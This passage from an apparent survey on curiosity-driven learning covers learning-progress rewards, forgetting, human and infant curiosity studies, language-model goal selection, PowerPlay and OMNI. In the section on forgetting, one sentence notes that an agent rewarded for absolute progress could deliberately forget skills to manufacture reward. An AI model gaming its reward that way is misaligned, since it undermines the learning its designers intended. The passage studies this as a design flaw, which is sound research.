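| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The agent that compared its model with the version one update earlier had a mild form of premature boredom. For seven of the eight behaviours, its attention was no more selective than random turning, because the two versions were often too similar to give a useful signal. The agent rewarded for prediction error fixed on the random wanderers in all eight cases. (The standard errors are large, 3.57 and 5.29 for the slow copy, and the plotted results use the best five of ten runs. The agents also received the spheres' positions directly and didn't have to find them in images.)

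### Never: forgetting and relearning

Suppose the agent repeatedly learns a toy and forgets it while busy elsewhere, so its error moves back and forth between 8 and 4. The three ways of counting progress then give very different totals.

| Error | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none yet | none yet | none yet |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
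| 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 8 | 16 |

After 1,000 such cycles, the totals are 0, 4,000 and 8,000. Signed progress can't grow without limit because its sum telescopes, but the other two measures can. An agent rewarded by either of those never gets bored, even though it knows no more than it did at the start.

Some forgetting seems unavoidable when a learner concentrates on one thing at a time. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves, for a simple class of learning problems, that ordering tasks to speed up learning necessarily causes some forgetting when the tasks have different best solutions. Neural networks fall outside that class, so the proof doesn't show how much they forget.

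Many designers use absolute progress anyway, because the alternatives work badly for a learner that forgets. Signed progress gives a negative reward for a skill that is getting worse, so the learner avoids the skill and loses more of it. Clipped progress gives no reward until the skill starts to recover, which may take a long time if the learner doesn't practise it.

In the Minecraft experiment, when the agent got better at fetching a surface item such as a sapling, the clipped version requested that item more often. The agent then spent more time above ground, improved at other surface items, and got even more requests for them. Meanwhile, it forgot how to fetch underground items. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number it could fetch dropped sharply. That number recovered after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, when the program detected progress underground again,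 and then the cycle repeated. The quick recovery suggests that the network had kept much of the skill.

The absolute version noticed the decline itself and sent the agent back underground before it forgot. At its best, the clipped version came close to the absolute one, with 79 items against 82, so the main benefit was stability. (Each version had only one run, which took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.)

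*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had already found, in tests that included adding decimal numbers, that using the absolute value of learning progress was crucial when a program picks a learner's next task. *TeachMyAgent* (2021) tested such programs more harshly by resetting the learner during training. ALP-GMM, which follows absolute progress, soon brought the learner back to its earlier level, but GoalGAN and SPDL never did. The learner also recovered with ADR, which relies on success thresholds instead of progress, so absolute progress isn't the only way to handle forgetting.

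In the Minecraft system, absolute progress only decides which item to request. The agent is rewarded for fetching items, so it gains nothing by forgetting a skill. If it were rewarded for absolute progress and planned far enough ahead, it would have a reason to forget skills deliberately to create progress.

### Never, for good reason: a world that keeps changing

An agent should stay interested in a target that keeps moving, but its prediction error may not fall. Suppose a needle moves up by 1 at every step and the agent always predicts the last position it saw. Its error is always 1, so its learning progress is zero, even though it learns the needle's new position at every step.

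Linke and colleagues separate rewards for improvement from rewards for the amount of learning, meaning how much the model changes. Their simplest amount-of-learning reward is the size of the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a learner that predicts a single number, the reward is

$$r = |w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}| = \alpha\,|\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ is the step size, the share of the error that the learner corrects each time. The needle gives a reward of 1 at every step.

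Static could give a steady reward too. If the numbers on a screen jump between 6 and −6, a learner whose estimate starts at 0 and whose step size is 0.5 moves its estimate by 3 at the first number, and the estimate keeps jumping around. With a step size of 0.01, the first move is only 0.06. The reward therefore works only if the learner detects that it isn't making progress and reduces its step size. Linke and colleagues call such learners introspective. Theirs used Autostep, which lowers the step size when errors keep changing sign and keeps it high when they mostly have the same sign.

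Their first test offered four actions, each showing the agent one number. One number never changed, two were noise around zero, and one drifted a little at every step, whether or not the agent was watching. An ideal agent would learn the constant quickly, take longer to find the averages of the noisy numbers, and then spend most of its time on the drifting one. Across all their experiments they tried about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, with 200 runs each.

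Among the introspective learners, the weight-change reward gave the lowest average error, 0.108. Rewards based on normalised error and on changes in uncertainty gave errors nearly as low, 0.109 and 0.110. Squared prediction error gave the highest, 0.292. A reward modelled on the progress measure in intelligent adaptive curiosity gave 0.124, and its agent chose all four actions about equally often.

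The progress reward had trouble with its window. With learners that kept a fixed step size, only one of twelve window settings led the agent to prefer the drifting number, and it compared two averages of about 1,000 errors each. Even then the learners had to learn slowly, because a fast learner keeps its error on the drifting number level and leaves no progress to see. With introspective learners, none of the settings worked. (This version used the absolute change in error, so the experiment didn't test the signed progress that Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot.)

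In a second test, the numbers swapped roles after 50,000 steps, and two of them then drifted. The weight-change reward with introspective learners still led to sensible choices. A third test had eight actions, including one whose number occasionally made large jumps. In that test, the weight-change reward beat every other reward and random choice, while several rewards made the agent choose the jumping number too often.

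In these tests, the agent stays interested but explores nothing new, because it keeps returning to the same few numbers. It would be just as interested in a drifting number that nobody needs to know as in a useful one.

In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022) extended the work to agents that move through a world and learn many predictions at once. They explain that the weight-change reward fades almost to zero when the world is fixed and the agent can store a separate value for every situation. When one network has to cover many situations, the reward keeps changing and needn't fade to zero.

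A changing reward is hard to plan for, as it was for Schmidhuber's controller, so McLeod and colleagues split the task in two. One part of the agent slowly learns where its actions lead, which stays the same, and another quickly tracks how much reward each place gives now. If a room's reward drops from 4 to 2, the agent updates its estimate for that room, and the value of every route leading there changes too. McLeod and colleagues prove that this split makes learning converge faster than a standard method. They also suggest tracking the trend, so that an agent could predict that a falling reward will keep falling, but this needs a record of earlier rewards from the same place.

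### Whether interest falls off during training

Most of these experiments report how well the agent learned, and few show how its interest changed over time. The clearest example is the room with the moving spheres, where Kim and colleagues report that the agent with the slow copy often concentrated on the lifelike spheres early on, then lost interest as its predictions became accurate. This is the local fading that the theory predicts. The room held nothing more interesting, so the experiment doesn't show where the agent's attention would have gone next.

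*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) builds boredom into the agent as a second model. The first model predicts the outcome of a given action, and the second tries to predict the outcome without knowing the action. The agent's reward is the second model's improvement. Once that model can predict what the agent's usual actions lead to, those outcomes lose their value, and the agent has to do something less predictable to get more reward.

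Over 128 runs in a simulated landscape of attracting and repelling points, the bored agent's final prediction error was 1.24%, against 1.29% for an otherwise similar agent rewarded for plain learning progress and 22% for one acting at random. The advantage over plain progress is small, though statistically reliable. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers from a fixed distribution, the error rose to 1.63%. When they instead drew at random from the rewards the bored agent had earned at the same point in training, the error was 1.30%. This suggests that how the reward changes over time matters, but they don't report whether the reward fades.

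DySCOVER, the 2026 robot system by Zarifis and colleagues, also uses a slow reference, but it reverses the subtraction. A small network learns from earlier training cycles what prediction error $b$ to expect for a given situation and action, and the agent's reward for an actual error $e$ is

$$r = \max\big(0,\ \log(e + \epsilon) - \log(b + \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. An error of 8 where the network expected 4 gives a reward of about 0.69. An error of 4 gives nothing, and neither does an error of 2, even though 2 would be a clear improvement. The robot earns reward when its model does worse than expected, so the reward doesn't measure learning progress. A model that had started to forget could even raise it.

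The robot also keeps its reward for badly reconstructed images, which isn't corrected for irreducible error. In the main test, adding the formula's reward to this image reward cut the vision model's final error by 14.5%, as mentioned earlier. The table gives the cuts in three variations of that test.

| Test | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Memory for past images cut from 200,000 frames to 16,000 | 15.3% |
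| A different robot arm | 9.5% |
| Objects added to the scene, another million steps | 9.7% |

In the main test, the robot needed about 4 million steps to reach the error it reached after 10 million with the image reward alone. Results varied by at most about 4% of the average across three repeats, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results show that the robot collected more useful images, but not whether its curiosity faded, because Zarifis and colleagues publish no record of the reward throughout training. The closest evidence is the test with added objects. The robot had trained in an empty scene, and when the objects appeared, it moved them further than a robot with only the image reward did, up to 17.9 centimetres in an average training cycle against 12.2. But the experimenters had put the objects within its reach, and without a record of its reward before and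 after, there is no way to tell whether its interest had faded in the empty scene and then returned.

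## Whether people and language models follow learning progress

Few of the robot studies record how a robot's interest rises and falls, but people can report theirs. Schmidhuber proposed an experiment that relies on such reports to test whether felt reward follows the speed of improvement. He also wanted brain measurements alongside the ratings, to locate where the reward comes from. Later experiments mostly measured something close to felt reward, such as boredom, free choices between activities, or how long an infant kept looking.

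### Boredom when progress stalls

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, had 25 students predict numbers between 0 and 100 and rate their boredom every few trials. In one game, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so predictions could improve. In another, the screen showed each number before the student answered, which left nothing to learn. In the third, every number was equally likely. These games closely match the toy, the dark room and the static, respectively.

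Students found the learnable game the least boring, the random game more boring, and the game that displayed its answers the most boring. Games in which errors fell more were also less boring, and the change in error accounted for about a quarter of the variation in boredom. That agrees with the theory, but the difference between the random game and the displayed-answer game doesn't quite fit, because neither allowed any progress and a pure progress reward would make them equally boring. Perhaps students kept hoping for a pattern in the random numbers. The measure of improvement, the average change in error from each trial to the next, is also rough. If those changes are signed, the average depends only on the first and last of a game's 30 errors.

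In a second experiment, students could quit a game whenever they liked and get a new one of a random kind. Accurate predictions earned them more points, so the game with the answers on display paid best. They still left it about as soon as the random game, and stayed significantly longer in the learnable one. Nobody played any game to its limit of 100 trials. This is good evidence that people will give up some external reward to leave an activity that has nothing to teach them. (The paper lists 20 students, although its statistics fit 24.)

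A third experiment shows that boredom with a task can also depend on what people expect to do next. Forty students played the same gambling game for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an interesting video rated the game as more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography, though each group had only about ten people. Schmidhuber's agent also treats a recording as boring when a better one is available, but these students couldn't switch to the video early.

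People might also be seeking variety instead of progress. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people avoided the more monotonous of two options, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. A major predictor of each person's choices was the entropy of the stimuli they had experienced, which is roughly how varied the stimuli were. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs an option that is varied but unlearnable, such as static.

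### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) included such an option in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They analysed data from 382 people who took part online for a flat payment of $1. On each trial, a person saw a cartoon monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. Each person completed 15 compulsory trials with each family, then 250 trials in which they chose the family. The researchers asked 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 could choose as they wished.

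| What decides the monster's food | Share of free trials, people told to learn | Share of free trials, people given no goal |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Nothing (random each time) | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People with the goal of learning spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn, and people without a goal spent the most time on the easiest one. Neither pattern looks like learning-progress curiosity. Still, 52 of the 186 people without a goal mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 people with the goal.

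To find out what drove each person's choices, Ten and colleagues gave every family $i$ a score:

$$U_i = w_{\text{PC}}\,\text{PC}_i + w_{\text{LP}}\,\text{LP}_i.$$

Here $\text{PC}_i$ is the person's success over the last 15 guesses about that family, and $\text{LP}_i$ is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. The model picks higher-scoring families more often. The two weights, fitted separately to each person, measure how much raw success and progress affect that person's choices.

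Suppose someone always guesses right about one family (success 1, progress 0), guesses at chance about the random one (0.5 and 0), and is getting better at a third (0.7 and 0.4). If this person's weights are −1 on success and 0 on progress, they seek difficulty. The families score −1, −0.5 and −0.7, so the random one scores highest. With weights of 0 and 1, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the family the person is still learning scores highest.

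The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. Its average AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, was 492, compared with 693 for random choice. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% for the choice a person actually made, against the 25% expected by chance, so the model still leaves much about people's choices unexplained.

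Ten and colleagues describe people as "sensitive" to progress, but the average weight on progress was small. On a normalised scale, it was 0.079 for people without a goal and 0.062 for people told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many people's weights must have been negative, which means that progress made them less likely to choose a family. The weight on success did differ between the groups, averaging 0.255 for people without a goal, who leaned towards what they were already good at, and −0.232 for people told to learn.

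The clearest support for the theory comes from two subgroups that both liked hard families. One consisted of people whose choices followed mainly progress, the other of people who mainly sought low success rates. After about 80 trials the difficulty-seekers drifted to the random family, while the progress-followers did so much less. By the end, 64% of the progress-followers had mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of the difficulty-seekers. This is the noisy-TV problem in people, along with the remedy that Schmidhuber proposed for machines in 1991. (Nobody assigned people to these subgroups, so the progress-followers may have done better for other reasons too.)

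The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether people leave activities they have mastered. Some people moved on, but many without a goal kept playing a game they could already win. The evidence is even weaker on what happens after people master the last skill. Everyone had to finish 250 trials, so nobody could show complete fading by stopping. People who mastered all three learnable families favoured the hardest of them and the random family, and some of that time may have come after they had nothing left to learn. The researchers would have had to add a fifth family at that point to test whether interest would revive.

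### Young children and infants

Poli, Meyer and colleagues report a related experiment in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022). Adults stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there, and they chose where to go next by how much progress they expected and how novel the place was.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, tested the idea with a hide-and-seek game. They recruited 102 children and analysed data from 87. A character hid behind a hedge on a touchscreen, and the child tapped the spot where they thought it would reappear. Children could switch between three characters at any time. The characters' hiding places differed in how scattered they were and how often they suddenly shifted. Children got no reward for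 good guesses and played for about four minutes on average.

When children switched, they tended to pick a character that was more novel and likely to bring more progress. The size of their errors had no detectable effect. The evidence for progress was weaker than the evidence for novelty, since the 95% interval for its odds ratio ran from 1.02 (almost no effect) to 1.99.

The decision to leave depended on how well a child was learning. Children whose guesses improved were more likely to leave a character when progress was low, as the theory predicts. The paper is inconsistent about the weaker learners. According to the results section, they were more likely to stay when progress was high, but according to the discussion, they were more likely to leave. The statistics fit the discussion better, because the effect has the opposite sign from the effect for stronger learners. Across the whole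 group, guesses did not improve significantly during the game, so the progress many children seemed to expect may never have come.

*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which 8-month-olds watched a shape vanish from the centre of a screen and reappear in one of four places. The shape reappeared in one favoured place 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Infants could choose when to stop watching, because the sequence ended when they looked away for more than a second. For each reappearance, the researchers calculated the information gain, which measures how much an ideal observer's beliefs about the shape's location would change. If the observer's belief in one place rises from 25% to 40%, and its belief in each of the others falls to 20%, the gain is about 0.08 bits.

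Infants looked longer when there was more information to gain and tended to look away when the shape stopped providing new information. Information gain shrinks with repetition even for a shape that remains 60% predictable, so an infant who followed it would leave a pattern once it was familiar, without needing to predict it perfectly. This is a form of local fading in children too young to have been told to learn.

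The same work also reports intelligence test scores for 60 children at three and a half. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely at eight months scored higher. This is a difference between children, though, and doesn't show that any child kept becoming curious about new things over those three years.

These studies also measure different things under similar names. Ten and colleagues compared two stretches of guesses, the hide-and-seek study used the change in error from one trial to the next, and the infant study used changes in belief. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that progress should count losses as well as gains, as many machine-learning systems do, and call for new experiments to distinguish the definitions. A good test would let people's skills decline and check whether they returned to them, which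 would take longer than any of these sessions.

### Language models choosing their own goals

The language models in the next two experiments received no reward for learning progress. If they follow it anyway, they must have learned to do so in training, much of which consists of predicting text that people wrote.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 trials, the player chose one of six potions to attempt, picked two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some recipes formed part of others. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the rest. People earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so they largely chose for themselves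 how much effort to make. Each model played 50 times in text, with the earlier trials in its prompt.

People spread their attempts widely. The entropy of their choices averaged 1.67, compared with 1.79 for choosing all six potions equally often. They brewed the right potion in 40% of the learning trials and 64% of the test trials on the same potions. After learning a recipe, they often rehearsed the ones they knew in regular cycles. A player who cared only about immediate progress wouldn't rehearse a known recipe, but it makes sense for a player who might forget.

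Most of the models behaved differently. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B found a recipe that worked and kept brewing it. They scored above people during learning, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had learned so few recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, also matched people badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people most closely. In the test it got nearly all of the six familiar potions right, and on the two new ones it came close to people's average of 15%. It also rotated through its goals as people did, though it spread its choices less evenly.

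Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores during learning but barely changed which goals GPT-5 chose. Telling them to act like the human participants made little difference. None of the five models is newer than 2025, and later ones may choose differently. (GPT-5.4, playing the on-screen version that people played, did not change the conclusions.)

The study didn't measure learning progress directly, so it can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it. A model that simply tended to alternate between options would produce much the same results.

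### Thirty hours on an island

Unlike the potion game, the experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had no fixed menu of choices. A coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received no task or score. Every hour the program cleared the model's working context and reset the island, but the agent's notes remained in text files. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

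The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew pictures with the cubes, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually far when the agent jumped before throwing it. It guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed, predicted that a block thrown while falling would go less far, and found that it did. Six agents discovered this trick, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible.

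Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents whose notes were blank. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the agents with blank notes. On a task of carrying objects to the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the others averaged 3.5. The model's weights never changed, so the notes must explain the difference. Deleting every mention of one technique, smashing the rock to make more cubes, from an agent's notes cut its towers from six to two and didn't change its other scores. Deleting the false claim that blocks must be thrown into place from another agent's notes made that agent better at building tall towers.

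The agents learned, but it's less clear that learning motivated them. Their instructions described them as curious and included the line "You get bored easily", and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to go on. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the description, but the skill tests used only agents that had it. If an agent acts bored because its instructions say it gets bored easily, its behavior is weak evidence of any drive of its own.

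One agent's history also suggests that agents can keep varying what they do after their discoveries stop. For roughly its first 13 hours, it made one discovery after another about the island's physics. From hour 15 to hour 30, it mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one each hour: a sundial, a star, a hexagram, then constellations. In 25 consecutive sessions, another agent checked its list of earlier drawings and picked a shape that wasn't on it. A search for novelty explains this behavior at least as well as a search for learning progress. The study has no hourly measure of what the agents learned, so it can't show whether their learning progress had already stopped.

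### Five conditions for a curious agent

Schmidhuber and several colleagues think that such agents don't yet deserve the word "curious". Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, set out five conditions, which they draw from the older research on curiosity rewards:

- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes there.
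- The agent chooses actions by where it expects its predictions to improve.
- The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once.
- The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

The first four make an agent curious within a domain that somebody else has chosen. Only open-ended curiosity needs the fifth.

They criticize present agents because a model's weights stay fixed while it works. Raising the randomness of its output, or generating many answers and keeping the best, samples more widely from the same model but doesn't improve any model of the environment. In their example, two agents study a new material. The first thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The second predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the one it expects to be most informative, and revises its hypotheses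 before choosing the next experiment.

Some methods called "curiosity" reward a model for unusual output, regardless of how the world responds. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the skills it learns as code, improves with experience but never scores a prediction, so it cannot seek out places where its predictions would improve. AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to raise a score, works on problems that people have defined.

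The island agents partly meet these standards. Their notes survive resets and demonstrably improve later performance, nobody tells them what to investigate, and the throwing experiment included a prediction and a test. But there is no evidence for the third condition, that they generally choose activities because they expect to learn from them. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent two actions of similar value to its task, then checking whether it prefers the more informative one and whether that preference disappears when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal. The island agents have no separate signal to remove, but an experimenter could start by removing the description of them as curious.

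According to the paper, some systems do meet the first four conditions. WorldLLM keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them as it observes, and chooses actions to improve them. Of the several curiosity rewards tested, the one based on prediction error worked best. The one based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate, which is a common problem.

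The main objection that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss concerns in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as its prompt fills with relevant examples. The weights don't change, but the predictions do, and the improvement comes from what the agent has just observed. Some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian inference, in which each example narrows down the possible explanations. One could even define a progress reward for it:

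$$r = \log_2 p(x \mid c_{\text{new}}) - \log_2 p(x \mid c_{\text{old}}),$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the contents of the prompt before and after an observation, and $x$ is some other outcome that the prompt doesn't contain. If the model's probability for $x$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit. (If the prompt did contain $x$, mere copying would count as learning, as it did with the memorised flicker of static.)

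Amayuelas and colleagues agree that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, and they treat it as a borderline case that designers could build on. But they reply that better predictions alone don't guide the agent's choices, and that the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context window. The potion game supports the first point, because GPT-5 could learn a recipe from its prompt and then used it over and over. The second point is weaker against agents that keep notes, though the notes eventually outgrow the context window too.

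This leaves open whether training could make a model act to improve its own in-context predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Elmoznino and others that rewarded a policy for the learning progress of a model with frozen weights. The reward worked only when the policy's actions left the environment unchanged, whereas every throw of the rock changes the island.

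## From mastered domains to new ones

An agent earns nothing from what it has already mastered. That is why curiosity fades, and it is also the starting point of the argument that curiosity spreads:

1. The agent earns reward only where its error can still fall.
2. Each domain holds a finite amount of this reward, so the agent eventually uses it up.
3. The agent can reach other learnable domains, and mastering one domain can make others learnable.
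4. The agent looks far enough ahead to value reaching them.

If all of this is true, the agent has a reason to work its way into new domains. Its total reward has no ceiling, because each new domain adds to the sum. (This also requires that the domains don't shrink too quickly. If each held half as much reward as the one before, 7, then 3.5, then 1.75, an endless supply would give less than 14 in all.)

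### A row of toys behind doors

Suppose the toys stand in a row of rooms, with a closed door between each room and the next. Opening a door takes one step and costs effort, which the agent counts as a negative reward of $c$. The agent's errors on each toy are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the error then stays at 1. One round, from a closed door to a mastered toy, takes five steps and gives rewards of $-c$, 0, 4, 2 and 1. For an agent that has mastered the toy on its own side of the door, the next round is worth

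$$V = -c + 4\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 + \gamma^4,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Staying put is worth 0, so the agent opens the door if $V$ is positive.

| Discount factor | Highest cost at which opening the door is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 5.35 |
| 0.99 | 6.82 |
| 1 | 7 |

If the penalty for opening the door is 3, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 opens it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 stays beside its mastered toy, and its curiosity fades completely even though there is a learnable toy behind the door.

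The choice is the same at every door, so an agent that opens one opens them all. At a cost of 3 it gains 4 per room, so its total reaches 400 after a hundred rooms and keeps growing. The discounted sum, which the agent maximises, is bounded. At a discount factor of 0.9, the endless row is worth only about 5.7, and the first room accounts for 2.4 of that.

Small changes to the row can stop this agent. If the penalties for opening successive doors are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it opens five doors and stops at the sixth. If ten empty steps lie between each door and its toy, the highest penalty the agent will accept falls from 5.35 to 1.87. If the first room has a lever that gives an external reward of 0.6 per pull, the agent does better by pulling the lever forever than by opening doors with a penalty of 3.

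If there is no penalty for going through a door, an agent that barely discounts future rewards would move from room to room without quite mastering anything. It earns an average of 1.5 per step if it leaves each toy after the third visit, but only 1.4 if it stays for all four.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows what is behind the door. But like the agent that learned to open red boxes, it can only expect the next toy to resemble the earlier ones.

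### Where the argument breaks down

If the row has only ten rooms, the agent can earn at most 70, minus the penalty for the doors. The total is also limited for any other closed list of tasks, however long.

The agent's model can also run out of capacity. Suppose it has room for only three toys, so learning a fourth means forgetting one of the others. Under a reward that covers the agent's whole history, like Schmidhuber's compression progress, the agent gains 7 for learning the new toy and loses 7 for forgetting the old one. Opening the door then only lowers its total reward, so it stops at the third room. A reward that compares errors only within each toy's own visits would still be 7 in each new room, so the agent would explore forever and never know more than three toys at once.

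An agent that considers only the next step won't pay for a door, any more than it would cross a dull corridor.

Looking further ahead is harder for agents built on language models, because the reward itself is hard to measure. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino and others prove that no reward calculated from a frozen model's prediction errors can measure learning progress without bias in general decision problems. Their reward worked only when actions left the environment unchanged, which excludes actions such as opening a door that change what the agent can do next.

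### PowerPlay: making up the next task

Schmidhuber's way around a closed task list is an agent that makes up its own tasks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that searches for a new task and a change to the agent's problem solver at the same time. It accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

- The old solver cannot solve the new task.
- The changed solver can solve it.
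- The changed solver can still solve every earlier task.

PowerPlay then adds the task to its list, keeps the changed solver and starts searching again. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

The search favours tasks that are short to describe and quick to check. In round $m$, it runs each candidate program of $l$ bits for up to $2^{m-l}$ steps, so in round 10 a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 7-bit program gets 8. If nothing succeeds, the next round doubles each program's step limit.

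Rechecking every old task would take longer as the list grew, so PowerPlay records which tasks use which parts of the solver and rechecks only those that a change could affect. Suppose one new skill takes 4 seconds to learn but changes a part of the solver that 100 old tasks use, while another takes 30 seconds and affects only two old tasks. At one second per check, learning and validating takes 104 seconds for the first skill and 32 seconds for the other, so PowerPlay finds the other one first.

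PowerPlay has no reward that could shrink, because a new skill either meets the conditions for acceptance or doesn't, and a trivial skill counts as much as an important one. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this makes the search greedy, so many easy tasks can delay a hard one that would be more useful in the long run. He expects the easy tasks to run out soon, because a solver with limited capacity has to reuse its parts, and the reused parts then solve many tasks it has never tried. But he also expects it to become harder to find new tasks that the solver can learn without forgetting old ones, much as people find it harder to learn truly new behaviour after early childhood. A learner with fixed capacity may therefore slow down even when the number of possible tasks is infinite.

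Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tried the method on two small problems. In one, a neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1, and each new task was to give some point the opposite of its current label. About half of the search time went to simplifying the network. At first a straight line separated the two labels. After a few tasks the boundary had to bend, and it became more complicated as tasks were added.

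In the other, a network moved a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task was to start from a given set of input numbers, move the window or not, and stop in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary computer, the network learned 340 tasks. Only 67 were new skills, with action sequences of up to 27 steps, and the rest made the network simpler or more efficient. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 for a task, but a new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average. Each new skill therefore mostly reused what the network had already learned, which supports the premise that mastering one thing can make others learnable.

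It's harder to say how far the network's abilities widened, because the photograph never changed and Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks to test whether its skills were useful. They compare it to a baby at play, whose parents can't tell what it has learned. They also note that PowerPlay has to treat a noisy version of a solved task as a new task, because it has no way to identify noise. They expect the solver to learn to ignore the noise eventually, but until then noise can supply new tasks that teach very little.

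### Endless variations of dull tasks

Later researchers mostly used learning progress as Kanitscheider and colleagues did in Minecraft, to choose a learner's next task from a long list. The program can switch to any task with no delay or effort, so these experiments can show whether following learning progress leads a learner from mastered tasks to new ones, but not whether an agent would spend time or effort to reach them.

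A long list of tasks may also contain very little to learn. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *OMNI*, using Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took 15 tasks from the game, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and called them interesting. They added 90 dull variations, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the learner always failed. When tasks were chosen by learning progress, the learner avoided the impossible ones, where its success rate never changed, but kept returning to the dull ones.

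Their remedy was to filter the tasks with GPT-3, a language model of the time. They gave it a list of the tasks the learner already did well and a few examples of human-style choices, then asked which other tasks people would find interesting. The program multiplied the weight of every dull task by 0.001. If the learner made equal progress on all 105 tasks, it would spend about 14% of its practice on the interesting ones without the filter and more than 99% with it.

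| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress with the filter | 82 | 14 |

The learner with the filter also learned more of the dull tasks, about 68 compared with 46 without the filter, although the filter steered it away from them. Skills from the interesting tasks evidently carried over. The figures are medians of ten runs, and a task counts as learned at a success rate of 20%.

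This result exposes a gap in the argument that curiosity spreads, because an endless supply of learnable tasks can still offer little to learn. Collecting six pieces of wood and collecting seven belong to the same domain because they involve learning nearly the same things, but a program that tracks progress separately for each task counts that learning twice. A reward for compressing the whole history should mostly avoid this, because the seventh piece of wood adds almost no new pattern.

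Zhang and colleagues made the dull tasks themselves by repeating the game's own tasks, and a filter that used perfect labels did about as well as GPT-3. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, but it is a weaker test of whether the model can judge what is worth learning when nobody knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show flaws once a system optimises for its judgements, and they suggest correcting it with human feedback.

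They also tried a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks as the learner improved and wrote code to check whether the learner had succeeded. The learner mastered 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when learning progress guided the choice among randomly generated tasks and none when the choice was random. Most of the randomly generated tasks were too hard, so the gap reflects GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks at least as much as its ability to pick interesting ones.

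### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

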